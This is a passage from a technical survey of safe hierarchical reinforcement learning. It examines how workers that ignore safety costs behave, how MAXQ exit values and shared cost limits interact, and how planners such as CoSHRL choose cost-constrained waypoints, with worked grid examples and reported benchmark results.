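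Removing the hazard patch from the direct route and placing three hazard cells on the detour distinguishes a cost-blind worker from one that seeks hazards. The cost-blind worker still takes the direct route, which is now safe. A worker that gains $w$ per hazard cell would take the detour if $w$ were above 4/3, because its return there, $-10 + 3w$, would exceed the −6 from the direct route.

A worker that "learns to disregard" cost becomes indifferent to it. This takes some learning, because an untrained network's output usually varies with all its inputs, including the hazard readings. If swerving at a hazard delays the worker, training removes the swerve, and it would remove a swerve at a harmless patch of carpet for the same reason.

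Records of where an agent goes can easily mislead on this point. In another *HASARD* task, the agent collects items on a map partly covered in lava, and some items lie on the lava. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO without the cost circled the map repeatedly, collecting as much as it could and ignoring the lava. A log of its positions would show many visits to lava, but it went there to collect items. The cave is a harder case because the fall that causes the damage also earns the reward so quickly. Still, if the game stopped deducting health for falls, the agent would earn the same reward and have just as much reason to jump.

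The size of the penalty needed to correct a worker depends on whether the worker is indifferent to harm or prefers it. If it is indifferent, the penalty only has to exceed the extra reward it gets from the hazardous route, so a very small penalty is enough when both routes earn the same reward. If the worker preferred harm, the penalty would also have to offset that preference.

### When a cost-blind worker is harmless

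In the simplest safe case, the shortest route happens to avoid every hazard. A designer can't count on this when the layout varies. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards at the start of every episode, and *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that they often lie on the path to the goal. A manager can make a safe shortest route more likely by choosing subgoals with no hazards in the way, which is the idea behind a family of methods covered later.

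A worker that ignores safety costs can also learn to avoid a hazard because it blocks the way, like the heavy vase that stops the robot. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym as having rigid pillars, vases that move when pushed, and areas called hazards, which are circles on the ground that don't impede the robot. The worker therefore learns to go around the pillars but not the circles.

Even a rigid obstacle only keeps the worker out of the space it occupies. The shortest way around a pillar passes along its edge, and touching it may already count as a violation. In the mazes of Gorbov and colleagues, each step within a set distance of a wall incurs a safety cost of 1, so a worker that takes the shortest path around a corner accumulates costs without hitting anything.

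A hazard that slows the worker down has the same effect as a penalty. If each hazard cell in the grid example adds $m$ steps, the direct route takes $6 + 3m$ steps, and the detour is faster when $m > 4/3$. The worker therefore still crosses the hazard if each cell adds one step, but takes the detour if each adds two.

The delay therefore has to be large enough, as another *HASARD* task shows. The agent is rewarded for delivering weapons, and heavier weapons are worth more. Carrying too much incurs a cost. In the normal version it also slows the agent down, but PPO trained without the cost signal still overloaded itself heavily. Its cost was 109, while two constrained versions of PPO stayed at around 50. In a stricter version, an overloaded agent loses everything it is carrying. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO then learned to leave the heavier weapons alone, even without a cost signal.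 Its average cost was 0.7, and each violation adds 10, so it committed roughly one violation every 14 episodes.

A designer can create this kind of protection deliberately. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending the episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint, which lets algorithms that don't account for safety costs solve constrained tasks. An agent that steps on a hazard loses any reward it would have earned later in the episode.

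Ending the episode at a hazard would backfire for many workers, however. A worker that earns −1 per step loses no future reward when the episode ends and avoids further deductions. In the grid example, it reaches the first hazard cell on its second step. If the episode ended there, its return would be −2, compared with −6 for crossing safely and −10 for the detour. Training would then push a previously indifferent worker towards the hazard. To prevent this, the designer would have to deduct more than 8 for ending the episode early. Negative-distance rewards have the same problem.

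Ending the episode when the agent is harmed can fail to teach it a safe route, even when rewards are positive. In a version of the cave task where any fall damage ends the episode, PPO without the cost still leapt and earned a reward of only 38. A version of PPO that adjusts its own penalty on cost learned to climb down and earned 194. PPO without the cost didn't find this more rewarding route, probably because its early leaps ended episodes before it could gain the experience it needed.

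All these protections are features of the environment, so the worker doesn't keep them when it moves to a different one. A worker trained in a warehouse where every hazard is a solid shelf may have a perfect safety record there, but its designers would learn little from that record about how it behaves around a wet floor.

### What changes as the worker improves

Early in training, a worker wanders and enters hazards by accident, roughly in proportion to how much of the floor the hazards cover and how long the worker takes to find the subgoal. These accidents become rarer as it improves and wanders less. But it also gets better at finding and following the shortest route, so when that route crosses a hazard, violations become more regular, until a skilled worker given the same start and subgoal crosses the same hazard nearly every time.

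The total cost can rise or fall with training. Suppose hazards cover a tenth of the floor and a novice needs 100 steps per subgoal, for a cost of about 10. An expert needs six steps and crosses three hazard cells on half its trips, for an average cost of 1.5. The expert is much safer per subgoal, but in an episode of 1,000 steps the novice reaches 10 subgoals at a total cost of 100, while the expert reaches about 167 at a total cost of 250. Many Safety Gym tasks work like this, with fixed-length episodes and a new goal each time the robot reaches the old one.

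Comparisons between stronger and weaker cost-blind agents are also mixed. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without the cost, using PPO and an older algorithm, TRPO. PPO earned more reward than TRPO in five of the six *HASARD* tasks, and its cost was higher in three of those five and lower in two. Ray and colleagues compared the same two algorithms in Safety Gym. With a four-legged robot, TRPO earned 31% less than PPO and exceeded the cost limit by 51% more, as one would expect from a clumsier agent. With a simple robot that only turns and drives, TRPO earned 44% more and its excess cost was about the same. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show how either agent's reward and cost changed during training.

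Heatmaps from *HASARD* come closer to showing the change over time. They record where an agent went while learning to collect health items and avoid poison. At first it moved at random and often bumped into walls. Then it learned a risky strategy with high rewards and high costs, which fits the predicted shift from accidents to shortcuts. It later became very cautious, and finally found a strategy that was both safe and rewarding. This agent had no manager, however. Training also adjusted its weight on cost, which started at zero, so only the earliest stages resemble the training of a cost-blind worker.

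No training curve in these studies tests the prediction directly. Ray and colleagues plot cost during training for single-level agents without a cost term. Gorbov and colleagues do the same for cost-blind hierarchies, as do Pankayaraj and Varakantham. All of them plot total cost, which combines accidents with shortcuts. A direct test would freeze the worker at several points in training and give it two sets of subgoals, one with a hazard on the shortest route and one with the hazard off to the side. If the prediction is right, cost on the second set should fall towards zero as the worker improves, while cost on the first should level off at that of the direct route.

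## Costs that depend on what happens outside the current subtask

Suppose a designer fixes a worker that ignores safety costs by subtracting every cost that arises during a subtask from the worker's reward, with a weight large enough to change its behavior. The worker now has an incentive to avoid the vase. The whole system can still violate its constraint, because some costs arise only after the subtask ends, and because staying within a limit on total cost also depends on the costs incurred in other subtasks.

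### Leaving by the nearest door

Dietterich uses a small maze to illustrate the effect of later consequences. A robot starts somewhere in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. An upper and a lower door connect the rooms, and every move earns a reward of −1. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "Exit", which ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and "GotoGoal", which ends at the goal. The rest of the trip is worth −2 from just beyond the upper door and −6 from just beyond the lower door.

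The Exit worker loses a point per move until it leaves the room, and the designer has rated the two doors equally, so the worker learns to take the nearer one. If the robot is one move from the lower door and three from the upper, the worker earns −1 by the lower door and −3 by the upper. But the whole trip earns −7 by the lower door and −5 by the upper. The worker therefore chooses the worse trip, even though its reward includes every point lost during its own subtask.

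MAXQ guarantees recursive optimality, which means that each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich distinguishes this from hierarchical optimality, which means earning the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy permits. Always taking the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. More training won't help, because the Exit worker's policy is already optimal for the reward it receives.

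The same thing happens if the lower door leads to a danger instead of a longer walk. Suppose both doors are equally far from the goal, but glassware covers the floor beyond the lower one. The Exit worker incurs no safety cost at either door. The GotoGoal worker incurs one for each glass it breaks, but it starts among the glasses and may be unable to leave without breaking some. Only the Exit worker could have prevented the damage, but its reward doesn't include the resulting safety cost.

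According to Dietterich, earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they studied subtasks that could end in only one state. Most subgoals for a robot can be satisfied by many different states. A robot can satisfy "holding the glass" with a firm grip around the base or a quick pinch at the rim, and the pinch may cause trouble only when a later subtask carries the glass across the room. In HRAC, where a subgoal is only a location on the floor, the robot could arrive at walking pace or at full speed.

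### Rating the exits

MAXQ's pseudo-reward for end states can repair this. If the designer sets it to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, the Exit worker's total for each route equals the reward for the whole trip. With $n_u$ moves to the upper door and $n_l$ to the lower, it now leaves by the upper door whenever

$$n_u + 2 < n_l + 6,$$

that is, unless the upper door is at least four moves further away. Dietterich notes that with the right exit values the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal, provided that the worker can use all the primitive actions.

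A person can work out the exit values in the maze by counting squares, but in a larger task an exit's value depends on how later workers behave, and it changes when they do. If the designer retrains the GotoGoal worker to move slowly around the glassware, the old values of both doors are out of date. When the environment emits safety costs as a separate signal, each exit also needs a second value for the safety cost still to come.

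In his experiments, Dietterich used the typical pseudo-reward, which is 0 for reaching the subgoal and a fixed penalty otherwise, and he reports that it worked very well. But it gives the same value to every exit that achieves the subgoal, good or bad, so both doors in the maze would get a 0.

He also found it easy to define the end of a subtask incorrectly. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the right-hand subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the worker there heads back out. The robot then shuttles between the rooms forever, even though each worker completes its own subtask optimally.

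A program can also estimate the exit values itself. Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, divide the states of a problem into regions, solve a local problem in each and combine the results. One of their algorithms starts with guesses for the exit values and solves each region as if the guesses were correct. It then calculates the exit values under the resulting policies, replaces the guesses with them and solves the regions again. Dietterich reports that they proved this converges to a hierarchically optimal policy.

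Initial guesses of 0 and 0 need only one correction in the maze. Solving the right room gives −2 and −6, and the next solution of the left room uses those values. If the robot could move back and forth between regions, each region's values would depend on the others', and the process could take many rounds. Dietterich points out that this repeated solving isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Dean and Lin were working on planning, where a program calculates with a known model of the environment. A robot that learned by trial and error would have to gather experience in every round, and might break a lot of glass while its guesses were wrong.

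The designer can also define several copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards, and let the level above learn which copy to call. One copy of Exit could favour the upper door and another the lower. In 1998, Ronald Parr automated the choice of pseudo-rewards so that the result comes as close to hierarchical optimality as the designer wants. Dietterich considers Parr's method quite inefficient, because it has to solve a series of optimisation problems that grow with the number of states in the subtask.

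In the reward-respecting options of Sutton and colleagues, the stopping value includes a learned estimate of the final state's value. If the task reward includes safety costs, that estimate can reflect a danger beyond the door. Sutton and colleagues advise against using the estimate alone, because the subtask would then approximate the main task and solving it would probably add nothing new. The subgoal bonus keeps the subtask distinct, but a large bonus for reaching the lower door could outweigh the risk to the glassware behind it.

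### A limit that several subtasks share

Exit values alone can't solve the problem of a shared cost limit. Suppose an episode has four subtasks in a row and a total safety cost limit of 5. Each subtask is like the earlier grid example, with a six-step route at a safety cost of 3 and a ten-step detour at no safety cost.

| Shortcuts taken | Total steps | Total cost | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
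| None | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| One | 36 | 3 | Yes |
| Two | 32 | 6 | No |
| All four | 24 | 12 | No |

The best permitted plan takes exactly one shortcut. Whether the worker should take the shortcut in the second subtask therefore depends on whether it took one in the first. But its input contains only the current state and subgoal, which are the same in both cases. A worker with a fixed response to each input will take the shortcut every time or never. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the worker takes all four shortcuts when the penalty per unit of cost is below 4/3 and none when it is above. This problem arises even though the worker receives every cost it incurs and each shortcut is acceptable on its own.

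A limit on the average cost over many episodes is easier to satisfy. Without observing the running total, the worker could take each shortcut at random with probability 5/12, for an average cost of exactly 5 and an average of about 33 steps. However, it would take two or more shortcuts, and so exceed 5, in about 55% of episodes. If the limit has to hold in every episode, a worker that doesn't observe the running total has to take the detour every time, because with any positive probability of taking each shortcut, it would sometimes take two in the same episode.

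Even the average version requires information from outside the subtask, because the right probability depends on the number of subtasks. It is 5/12 for four subtasks and 1/6 for ten. Someone has to choose it based on the whole task, and choose it again if the manager starts setting more subgoals.

Giving the worker the running total would let it stop after one shortcut. This is enough when all the shortcuts save the same number of steps. If the first saves 4 steps and the third saves 20, the worker should hold back in the first subtask even though it has spent nothing. To know that, it would need an estimate of what the remaining allowance is worth later on, or an instruction from a manager that has one. (Ways of splitting a limit among subtasks come up later, with the methods that pass the cost to the worker.)

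### Reusing the worker in another task

The four-subtask example also shows how a worker can become unsafe without changing. Suppose a designer trains the worker for a job with only one such subtask, using a penalty of 1 per unit of cost. It learns the direct route, incurs a cost of 3 and stays within the limit of 5. Another team then uses it in the four-subtask job, where it incurs a cost of 12 and exceeds the limit, even though the hazards and the limit are the same as before.

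The opposite mistake is possible too. With a penalty of 2 the worker learns the detour, and it will still take ten steps in a job where the six-step route is perfectly acceptable. Its policy records which route to take but not the trade-off that led to it. (The next group of methods includes one that reuses a single worker under several limits.)

Reusing a trained hierarchy can help it learn a new task. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) trained a manager and worker to reach a green tile in a small grid maze, then moved the tile to a different room. Starting from the trained hierarchy, with the worker no longer exploring, learning converged after about 6,800 episodes. A hierarchy trained from scratch on the second tile took about 8,600 episodes and ended with a lower reward. But only the tile's position changed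 between the two tasks, and the maze had no safety costs. Reusing a worker's learned behavior is riskier when the new room contains something it should avoid.

Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs transfer well between tasks applies to only part of this problem. A worker could reuse what it has learned about where collisions happen, but how much cost a subtask may incur depends on the limit and on the rest of the job. Once training has built both into the worker's choice of route, the designer can't change the allowed cost without retraining the worker.

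### The case for keeping subtasks independent

Workers that took the whole task into account might avoid these failures, but they would be harder to reuse. Dietterich deliberately settled for recursive optimality because it lets a program solve each subtask without reference to the context in which it runs. In the taxi task, for example, "get" and "put" can share one "navigate" subtask. If the best route depended on which one called it, the program would need to learn navigation separately for each.

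Independence also makes the subtasks much smaller. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1999), Dietterich points out that people can walk from the bedroom to the kitchen without thinking about where their car is. Leaving out irrelevant variables in this way reduces the number of values MAXQ stores for the taxi task from 14,000 to 632, compared with 3,000 for ordinary single-level learning. In his experiments on a noisy taxi task and a larger navigation task, MAXQ learned more slowly than the single-level method when it kept all the variables, and much faster when it dropped the irrelevant ones. So much of the benefit of this hierarchy comes from the independence of its subtasks.

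A shared cost limit would remove some of the compactness that makes the hierarchy attractive. "Navigate" accounts for 400 of the hierarchy's 632 values (25 positions × 4 targets × 4 moves). If it also had to observe a remaining allowance from 0 to 5, those 400 values would become 2,400, and the total would rise to at least 2,632. The hierarchy would still be smaller than the single-level learner, which would grow from 3,000 values to 18,000.

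Dietterich's test for leaving out variables wouldn't reveal this problem. A variable is irrelevant to a subtask if it affects neither how the relevant variables change nor the reward that the subtask's actions earn. In the taxi grid, where moves are deterministic, the accumulated cost meets both conditions, because the taxi moves the same way and loses the same points whether that cost is 0 or 5. The test is meant to preserve reward, so it lets the designer drop the variable that the limit depends on. If the task reward included a deduction for going over the limit, the variable would fail the test and the designer would have to keep it.

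An independent worker is enough for some safety requirements. When a cost arises immediately and has no later effects, as with a light vase that tips over at a touch, the worker can receive all of it during the subtask. If the limit is zero, the worker also doesn't need to track accumulated cost, because no shortcut with a cost is allowed. An independent worker is also easier to test. With 25 positions and 4 targets, a tester could run "navigate" in all 100 situations and know how it will behave in any job that calls it. Adding the allowance to the worker's input would raise the number of situations to 600. A designer who can express a requirement as "never do this" has good reason to do so, provided a safe route always exists.

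### What the convergence proofs cover

Theorists have proved that both levels of a feudal hierarchy can learn at the same time and still converge on a solution. Convergence is harder than in a single-level program because the manager's environment changes as the worker improves, so a subgoal that failed earlier may succeed later.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023), in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two levels as two linked decision problems. They assume that there are finitely many states, actions and subgoals, and that the worker's policy converges. They also assume that the time $\tau$ for which a subgoal lasts is random, with

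$$P(\tau = t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a subgoal lasts nine steps on average but occasionally lasts much longer. The manager must also keep trying every subgoal in every state, and its learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace.

Carvalho and colleagues first prove that the manager's transition probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the worker's policy, so if the worker's policy converges, the manager's problem does too. They then prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, converges with probability 1 on such a problem. The worker can use any algorithm that converges, including Q-learning, and the argument extends to more than two levels. The result covers only programs that store a separate value for each case, so it doesn't apply to the neural networks in HIRO or FeUdal Networks.

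In AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), a plain-language summary, Carvalho writes that Q-learning converges "to the correct solution at all levels of the hierarchy". Here, "correct" means optimal for the reward that each level receives. The worker's estimates converge to the solution of

$$Q^l(x,\omega,a) = r^l(x,\omega,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^l(x',\omega,a')\big],$$

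where $x$ is the state, $\omega$ is the subgoal, $a$ is the action, $x'$ is the next state and $r^l$ is the worker's reward. If the designer left the safety cost out of $r^l$, it is missing from the equation and from the solution. Convergence then guarantees that the worker will end up ignoring the cost. Carvalho and colleagues place almost no restriction on $r^l$, but they recommend that it should lead the worker to its subgoal regardless of the manager's long-term plan.

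In Carvalho and colleagues' example, an ant in a windy maze earns 1 point for moving in the direction the manager requested, loses 1 for moving the opposite way and gets 0 for staying put. If we put a harmful puddle in the square to the west, the ant still earns 1 point for stepping into it when the manager asks for west and the wind allows it. If the task reward includes the harm, the manager will correctly learn that asking for west from that square is a bad idea with an ant that doesn't avoid puddles. Carvalho and colleagues note that the manager's learning would converge even if the worker settled on a policy that wasn't optimal, because the manager learns the best subgoals for whatever worker it has.

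The guarantee also applies only at the end of training. To satisfy the assumptions, the manager must keep trying every subgoal in every state, including subgoals that send the ant into the puddle.

Manenti and Iannelli drop the assumption that the worker converges and prove that both levels converge together. In their version, each subgoal lasts a fixed number of steps, and the worker's learning rate has to shrink more slowly than the manager's so that the worker adapts faster. They show that the two levels converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better on its own objective by changing its policy alone. It is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the manager makes the best choice given how the worker will respond.

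An equilibrium can be bad for the task as a whole. In the grid example, suppose the task reward is −1 per step and −2 per unit of safety cost, while the worker's reward is only the −1 per step. The manager then earns −12 on the direct route and −10 on the detour, while the worker earns −6 on the direct route and −10 on the detour. If the manager has no other subgoal to offer, the two levels settle on the direct route, because the worker would lose 4 points by switching. In Manenti and Iannelli's maze, the hierarchy converged to the same total reward as ordinary Q-learning, but there the worker had nothing to gain from a route that was bad for the manager.

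Their design helps with later consequences because the worker's estimates continue past the end of a subgoal and through those that follow. If the designer included safety costs in the worker's reward, the glassware beyond the lower door would count against that door, with some discounting for delay. Manenti and Iannelli found that including some of the task reward in the worker's reward sped up learning, so this change need not reduce performance. However, the worker's estimates then depend on which subgoals the manager sets next, which gives up some of the independence that Dietterich wanted. And the worker still observes only the state, the subgoal and the number of steps since the subgoal was set, so it cannot tell the first shortcut from the second.

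## Choosing safer subgoals for a worker that ignores cost

A manager can track the accumulated safety cost that its worker doesn't observe. A designer can therefore let the worker ignore cost, estimate the cost of its trips to subgoals, and have the manager choose subgoals the worker can reach within the cost limit. In the main systems of this kind, the manager is a search algorithm instead of a learned policy. Researchers call the subgoals along a planned route waypoints.

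### Planning over the worker's own estimates

Most of these systems build on SORB, which *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) introduced to help a worker reach distant goals. The worker loses 1 point per step until it arrives, so reversing the sign of its value estimate gives the predicted number of steps to the goal. SORB takes states the worker has already visited and connects pairs whose predicted distance is below a cut-off. It then finds the shortest path through this graph, and the worker heads for each waypoint in turn. On simple 2D maps, the worker failed to reach distant goals alone, but with SORB's waypoints it reached goals more than 100 steps away.

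SORB does not use safety costs. The worker minimises steps within each trip and the planner minimises them over the whole route, so both levels favour going through a hazard when that saves time. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a longer, safer path may be preferable when safety matters. Newer planners don't necessarily consider safety either. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, also picks waypoints for an already trained worker by predicted distance.

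### How CoSHRL adds cost to the search

In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) introduced CoSHRL, which gives the planner a cost limit. Lu, Varakantham and Sinha (2023) described an earlier version, CoP-RL, in *Conditioning Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning on Flexible Constraints*. They considered it impractical, with existing methods, for a manager to give its worker a separate cost budget for each trip (the next section covers attempts to do so).

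CoSHRL's worker learns much as SORB's does. It practises short trips between random pairs of nearby states, loses 1 point per step, and never receives the cost. Its policy stays fixed after training.

A separate network then learns to predict the total cost of this worker's trip between any two nearby states. It outputs a probability for each value in a fixed set of possible totals. Suppose the worker incurs a cost of 2 on its first step, and the network predicts that the rest of the trip will cost 0 or 3 with equal probability. The training target for the whole trip is then 2 or 5 with equal probability. Any total above the highest value in the set is counted as that value, so the network can't distinguish between very high costs.

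Lu and colleagues estimate the whole distribution because an average can hide rare disasters. Their example is an electric car that should hardly ever run out of charge on a highway. They limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. The designer chooses the share $\alpha$ of outcomes that count as the worst:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

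Here $C$ is the total cost, and $\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)$, the value at risk, is the smallest number that $C$ exceeds with probability at most $u$. If 90 trips out of 100 cost 2 and the other ten cost 20, the average is 3.8, which meets a limit of 5, but the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 20, which exceeds it. With $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible cost. If the CVaR is within the limit, at most a share $\alpha$ of outcomes exceed the limit.

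For a path through waypoints $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$, the planning problem is

$$\max \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} V(w_i, w_{i+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} V_c(w_i, w_{i+1})\Big) \le K.$$

$V$ is the worker's expected return for a trip (minus its expected number of steps), $V_c$ is the uncertain cost of that trip, and $K$ is Lu and colleagues' symbol for the cost limit.

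CoSHRL solves this with a constrained version of RRT*, a standard path-planning algorithm that grows a tree of paths outwards from the start. In each round, the search picks a random point and moves towards it from the nearest state in the tree, up to a maximum distance, to get a candidate waypoint. It connects the candidate to whichever nearby state gives the shortest path from the start, provided that the connecting edge passes a cost check. It then reroutes other nearby states through the new waypoint if that shortens their paths and the new edges pass the same check. After finding a path to the goal, it keeps sampling to improve that path.

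The cost check combines the cost distributions of all the trips from the start to the candidate, and rejects the edge if the CVaR of the total exceeds $K$. Suppose a path has two trips, each of which costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The total is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01, so the worst tenth of outcomes averages 11. Adding the two trips' CVaRs would give 20. With a limit of 15, the search would accept this path, while a check that added the CVaRs would reject it.

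This calculation treats the trips' costs as independent. If wet floors make both trips costly on the same days, the total cost is 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes then averages 20, so the search has accepted a path that exceeds the limit.

Lu and colleagues prove that with enough samples the search approaches the shortest path within the limit. With a finite number of samples, it can still miss a permitted path, partly because the tree keeps only one path to each state. Suppose one path to a doorway takes five steps and has a cost of 4, another takes seven steps and has no cost, and the rest of the route has a cost of 3. With a limit of 5, the search keeps the five-step path and then rejects the next edge because the total would be 7. The planner in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) would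 keep both paths, because it discards a path only if another reaches the same state with no more steps and no more risk.

### Results in the maze and in ViZDoom

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with a hazard in each of the two left-hand rooms. The robot started at a random point in the bottom left room and had to reach a random goal in the top right one. Each step in a hazard cost 1. CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly every run, and its paths went deeper into the hazards when the cost limit was higher. It exceeded the limit in 4% of runs when the limit was 4, and in 6% when it was 7 or 10. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors in the predicted cost can grow as the robot spends longer in hazards.

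In a harder version, each hazardous step had a cost of 0, 1 or 2, chosen at random. The limit stayed at 10 while $\alpha$ varied, with 100 runs per setting.

| Planner | Runs over the limit | Average path length | Average cost | Worst 90% | Worst 50% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORB | 30.5% | 52.98 | 8.06 | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 16% | 47.83 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 |
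| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 11% | 48.58 | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 7% | 48.60 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 |

Each "worst" column gives the average cost of that share of runs. CoSHRL met its constraint for $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ but missed it for $\alpha = 0.1$, where the worst tenth of runs averaged 12.11. Lu and colleagues attribute the miss to using a short list of values to approximate a distribution with rare high costs.

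SORB, which had no cost information, exceeded the limit in 30.5% of runs. Its average cost of 8.06 would, by luck, have satisfied an ordinary limit of 10 on the average. So the comparison shows that a manager with cost information can reduce violations while its worker ignores cost, but not whether choosing subgoals works better than training the worker to avoid hazards. Lu and colleagues tried two single-level methods that take cost into account, but left them out of the later tests because these methods almost never reached the goal.

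Some of the improvement over SORB may come from the better search. CoSHRL's paths were 8–10% shorter than SORB's even with a cost limit, and it also reached the goal more often in a maze without hazards. The rows for CoSHRL give cleaner evidence because only $\alpha$ differs between them. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 cut the average cost by 18% and lengthened the paths by less than 2%. The share of runs over the limit fell from 16% to 7%, although with 100 runs per setting, that is only nine runs.

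On their project page, Lu and colleagues also show CoSHRL in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom, where the worker navigates from images. With the cost limit set to 0, the worker follows the waypoints to its goal without entering the hazard. One trajectory is little evidence of how often the method succeeds, but it suggests that the approach isn't limited to robots that receive their exact coordinates.

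Feng and colleagues come closer to separating the contributions of the two levels. Their planner drops any edge whose predicted cost exceeds a cut-off, and they also train the worker on cost. On the hardest 2D problems, a single robot's average cost was 3.98 with an ordinary worker, 4.19 with the cost-trained worker, and 3.09 with the cost-trained worker plus safer waypoints. Since training the worker on cost didn't help by itself, the waypoints probably account for most of the improvement. But they tested only 50 problems, and the costs varied widely between them.

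The relative contributions were different in four simulated indoor scenes, where the robot navigated from images. On the hardest problems there, training the worker on cost reduced average cost by 22–42%, and adding safer waypoints reduced the remaining cost by another 6–25%. Feng and colleagues didn't test the safer waypoints with a worker that ignores cost, which would have measured the effect of subgoal choice directly.

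### Changing the limit without retraining

Because CoSHRL applies the cost limit $K$ only during the search, a designer can change $K$ and plan again with the same worker and the same cost network. This solves much of the reuse problem from the four-subtask example. A planner that tracks the accumulated cost can let the worker take the direct route once and add waypoints to send it around the hazard the other three times, for a total of 36 steps and a cost of 3. If the limit rises to 6, a new search can let the worker take the direct route twice.

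For this to work, the planner has to track the total cost of the route. Feng and colleagues' planner applies a cut-off to each edge, which doesn't limit the total: ten edges with a cost of 1 each would pass a cut-off of 2 and still add up to 10. Parimi and Williams replaced that cut-off with a total risk budget, which several robots can share. They tried five budgets for each problem, ranging from the risk of the safest plan to that of the shortest. With tight budgets the robots made wide detours, and with looser ones they took more direct routes, without any retraining. Their worker had been trained on cost, though, so their results don't show what a planner can do with a worker that ignores it.

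Adding a new kind of cost takes more work than changing a limit. If the designer decides that the robot should also avoid noise near a bedroom, the cost network has to be trained on new data about which trips are noisy. The worker doesn't have to change, because the network only predicts the cost of what the worker already does.

However, the approach offers no protection during training. The cost network learns about hazards from the worker's experience, and a worker that ignores cost gains that experience by moving through them. This is acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive on a real robot.

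### What an extra waypoint can and cannot fix

The manager can choose only among the routes that the worker would take anyway. How much this matters depends on the hazard. In the earlier grid example, the start is at (0, 0), the subgoal is at (6, 0), and a hazardous patch covers columns 2 to 4 and extends one cell to either side of the direct route. If the manager does not intervene, the worker goes straight through the patch at a safety cost of 3.

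The manager might try a single waypoint beside the patch, at (3, 2). The worker needs three moves forward and two sideways to get there, and nothing favors one order over another. Only three of the ten possible orders avoid the patch. Two waypoints at the corners, (1, 2) and (5, 2), keep the worker out of it. Every shortest route from the start to (1, 2) and from (5, 2) to the subgoal avoids the patch, and the only shortest route between the two waypoints runs alongside it. The robot now takes ten steps and incurs no safety cost, although its worker still ignores hazards.

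Now suppose the patch is a wet floor that fills a corridor from wall to wall and is dangerous only if the robot runs on it. Running across each of its three cells takes one step and costs 1, while walking takes two steps and costs nothing. The robot could cross safely in nine steps, but a worker that loses a point per step will always run. Even if the manager adds a waypoint in every cell, the cost stays at 3, because running is also the fastest way to the next cell.

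In general, when the costs are known, waypoints can satisfy a limit only if

$$K \ge \min_{w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C(w_i, w_{i+1}),$$

where $C(w_i, w_{i+1})$ is the cost of the trip as this worker makes it, and the start $w_0$ and goal $w_n$ are fixed. In the first version of the grid the right-hand side is 0, and in the corridor it is 3. A more careful worker would lower it to 0 in the corridor as well.

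Parimi and Williams' planner calculates this minimum from its cost estimates, and finds no plan if even the safest path exceeds the budget. This failure is at least useful, because the designer learns of the problem before the robot moves. But it doesn't show whether the task is impossible to do safely or merely needs a different worker.

A more detailed subgoal would give the manager more control. In the corridor, it could specify that the robot arrive in each cell at walking pace. The worker would then have to learn to reach combinations of position and speed, which is harder than reaching positions alone. If the waypoints were widely spaced, the robot might also run most of the way and slow down just before each one. Gorbov and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed the worker-level protection from their method. Costs varied more because the robot could violate constraints on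 the way to a safe subgoal.

### When the cost estimates are wrong

A planner that relies on cost estimates tends to select routes whose costs are underestimated. Suppose there are 20 possible routes, each with a true cost of 6, and the limit is 5, so the planner should reject them all. Suppose also that each estimate is independently too low by 2, correct, or too high by 2, with equal probability, which makes the estimates right on average. About a third of the routes will then appear to cost 4. The chance that at least one passes the check is over 99.9%, and any route that passes will break the limit.

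Eysenbach and colleagues had the same problem with distances. If the network wrongly predicts that two distant states are close together, the search plans a path through this false shortcut, or "wormhole". They trained several networks and combined the predictions, which was crucial when the worker navigated from images. A designer could also train several networks to predict costs and use the highest prediction, though this would rule out some safe routes.

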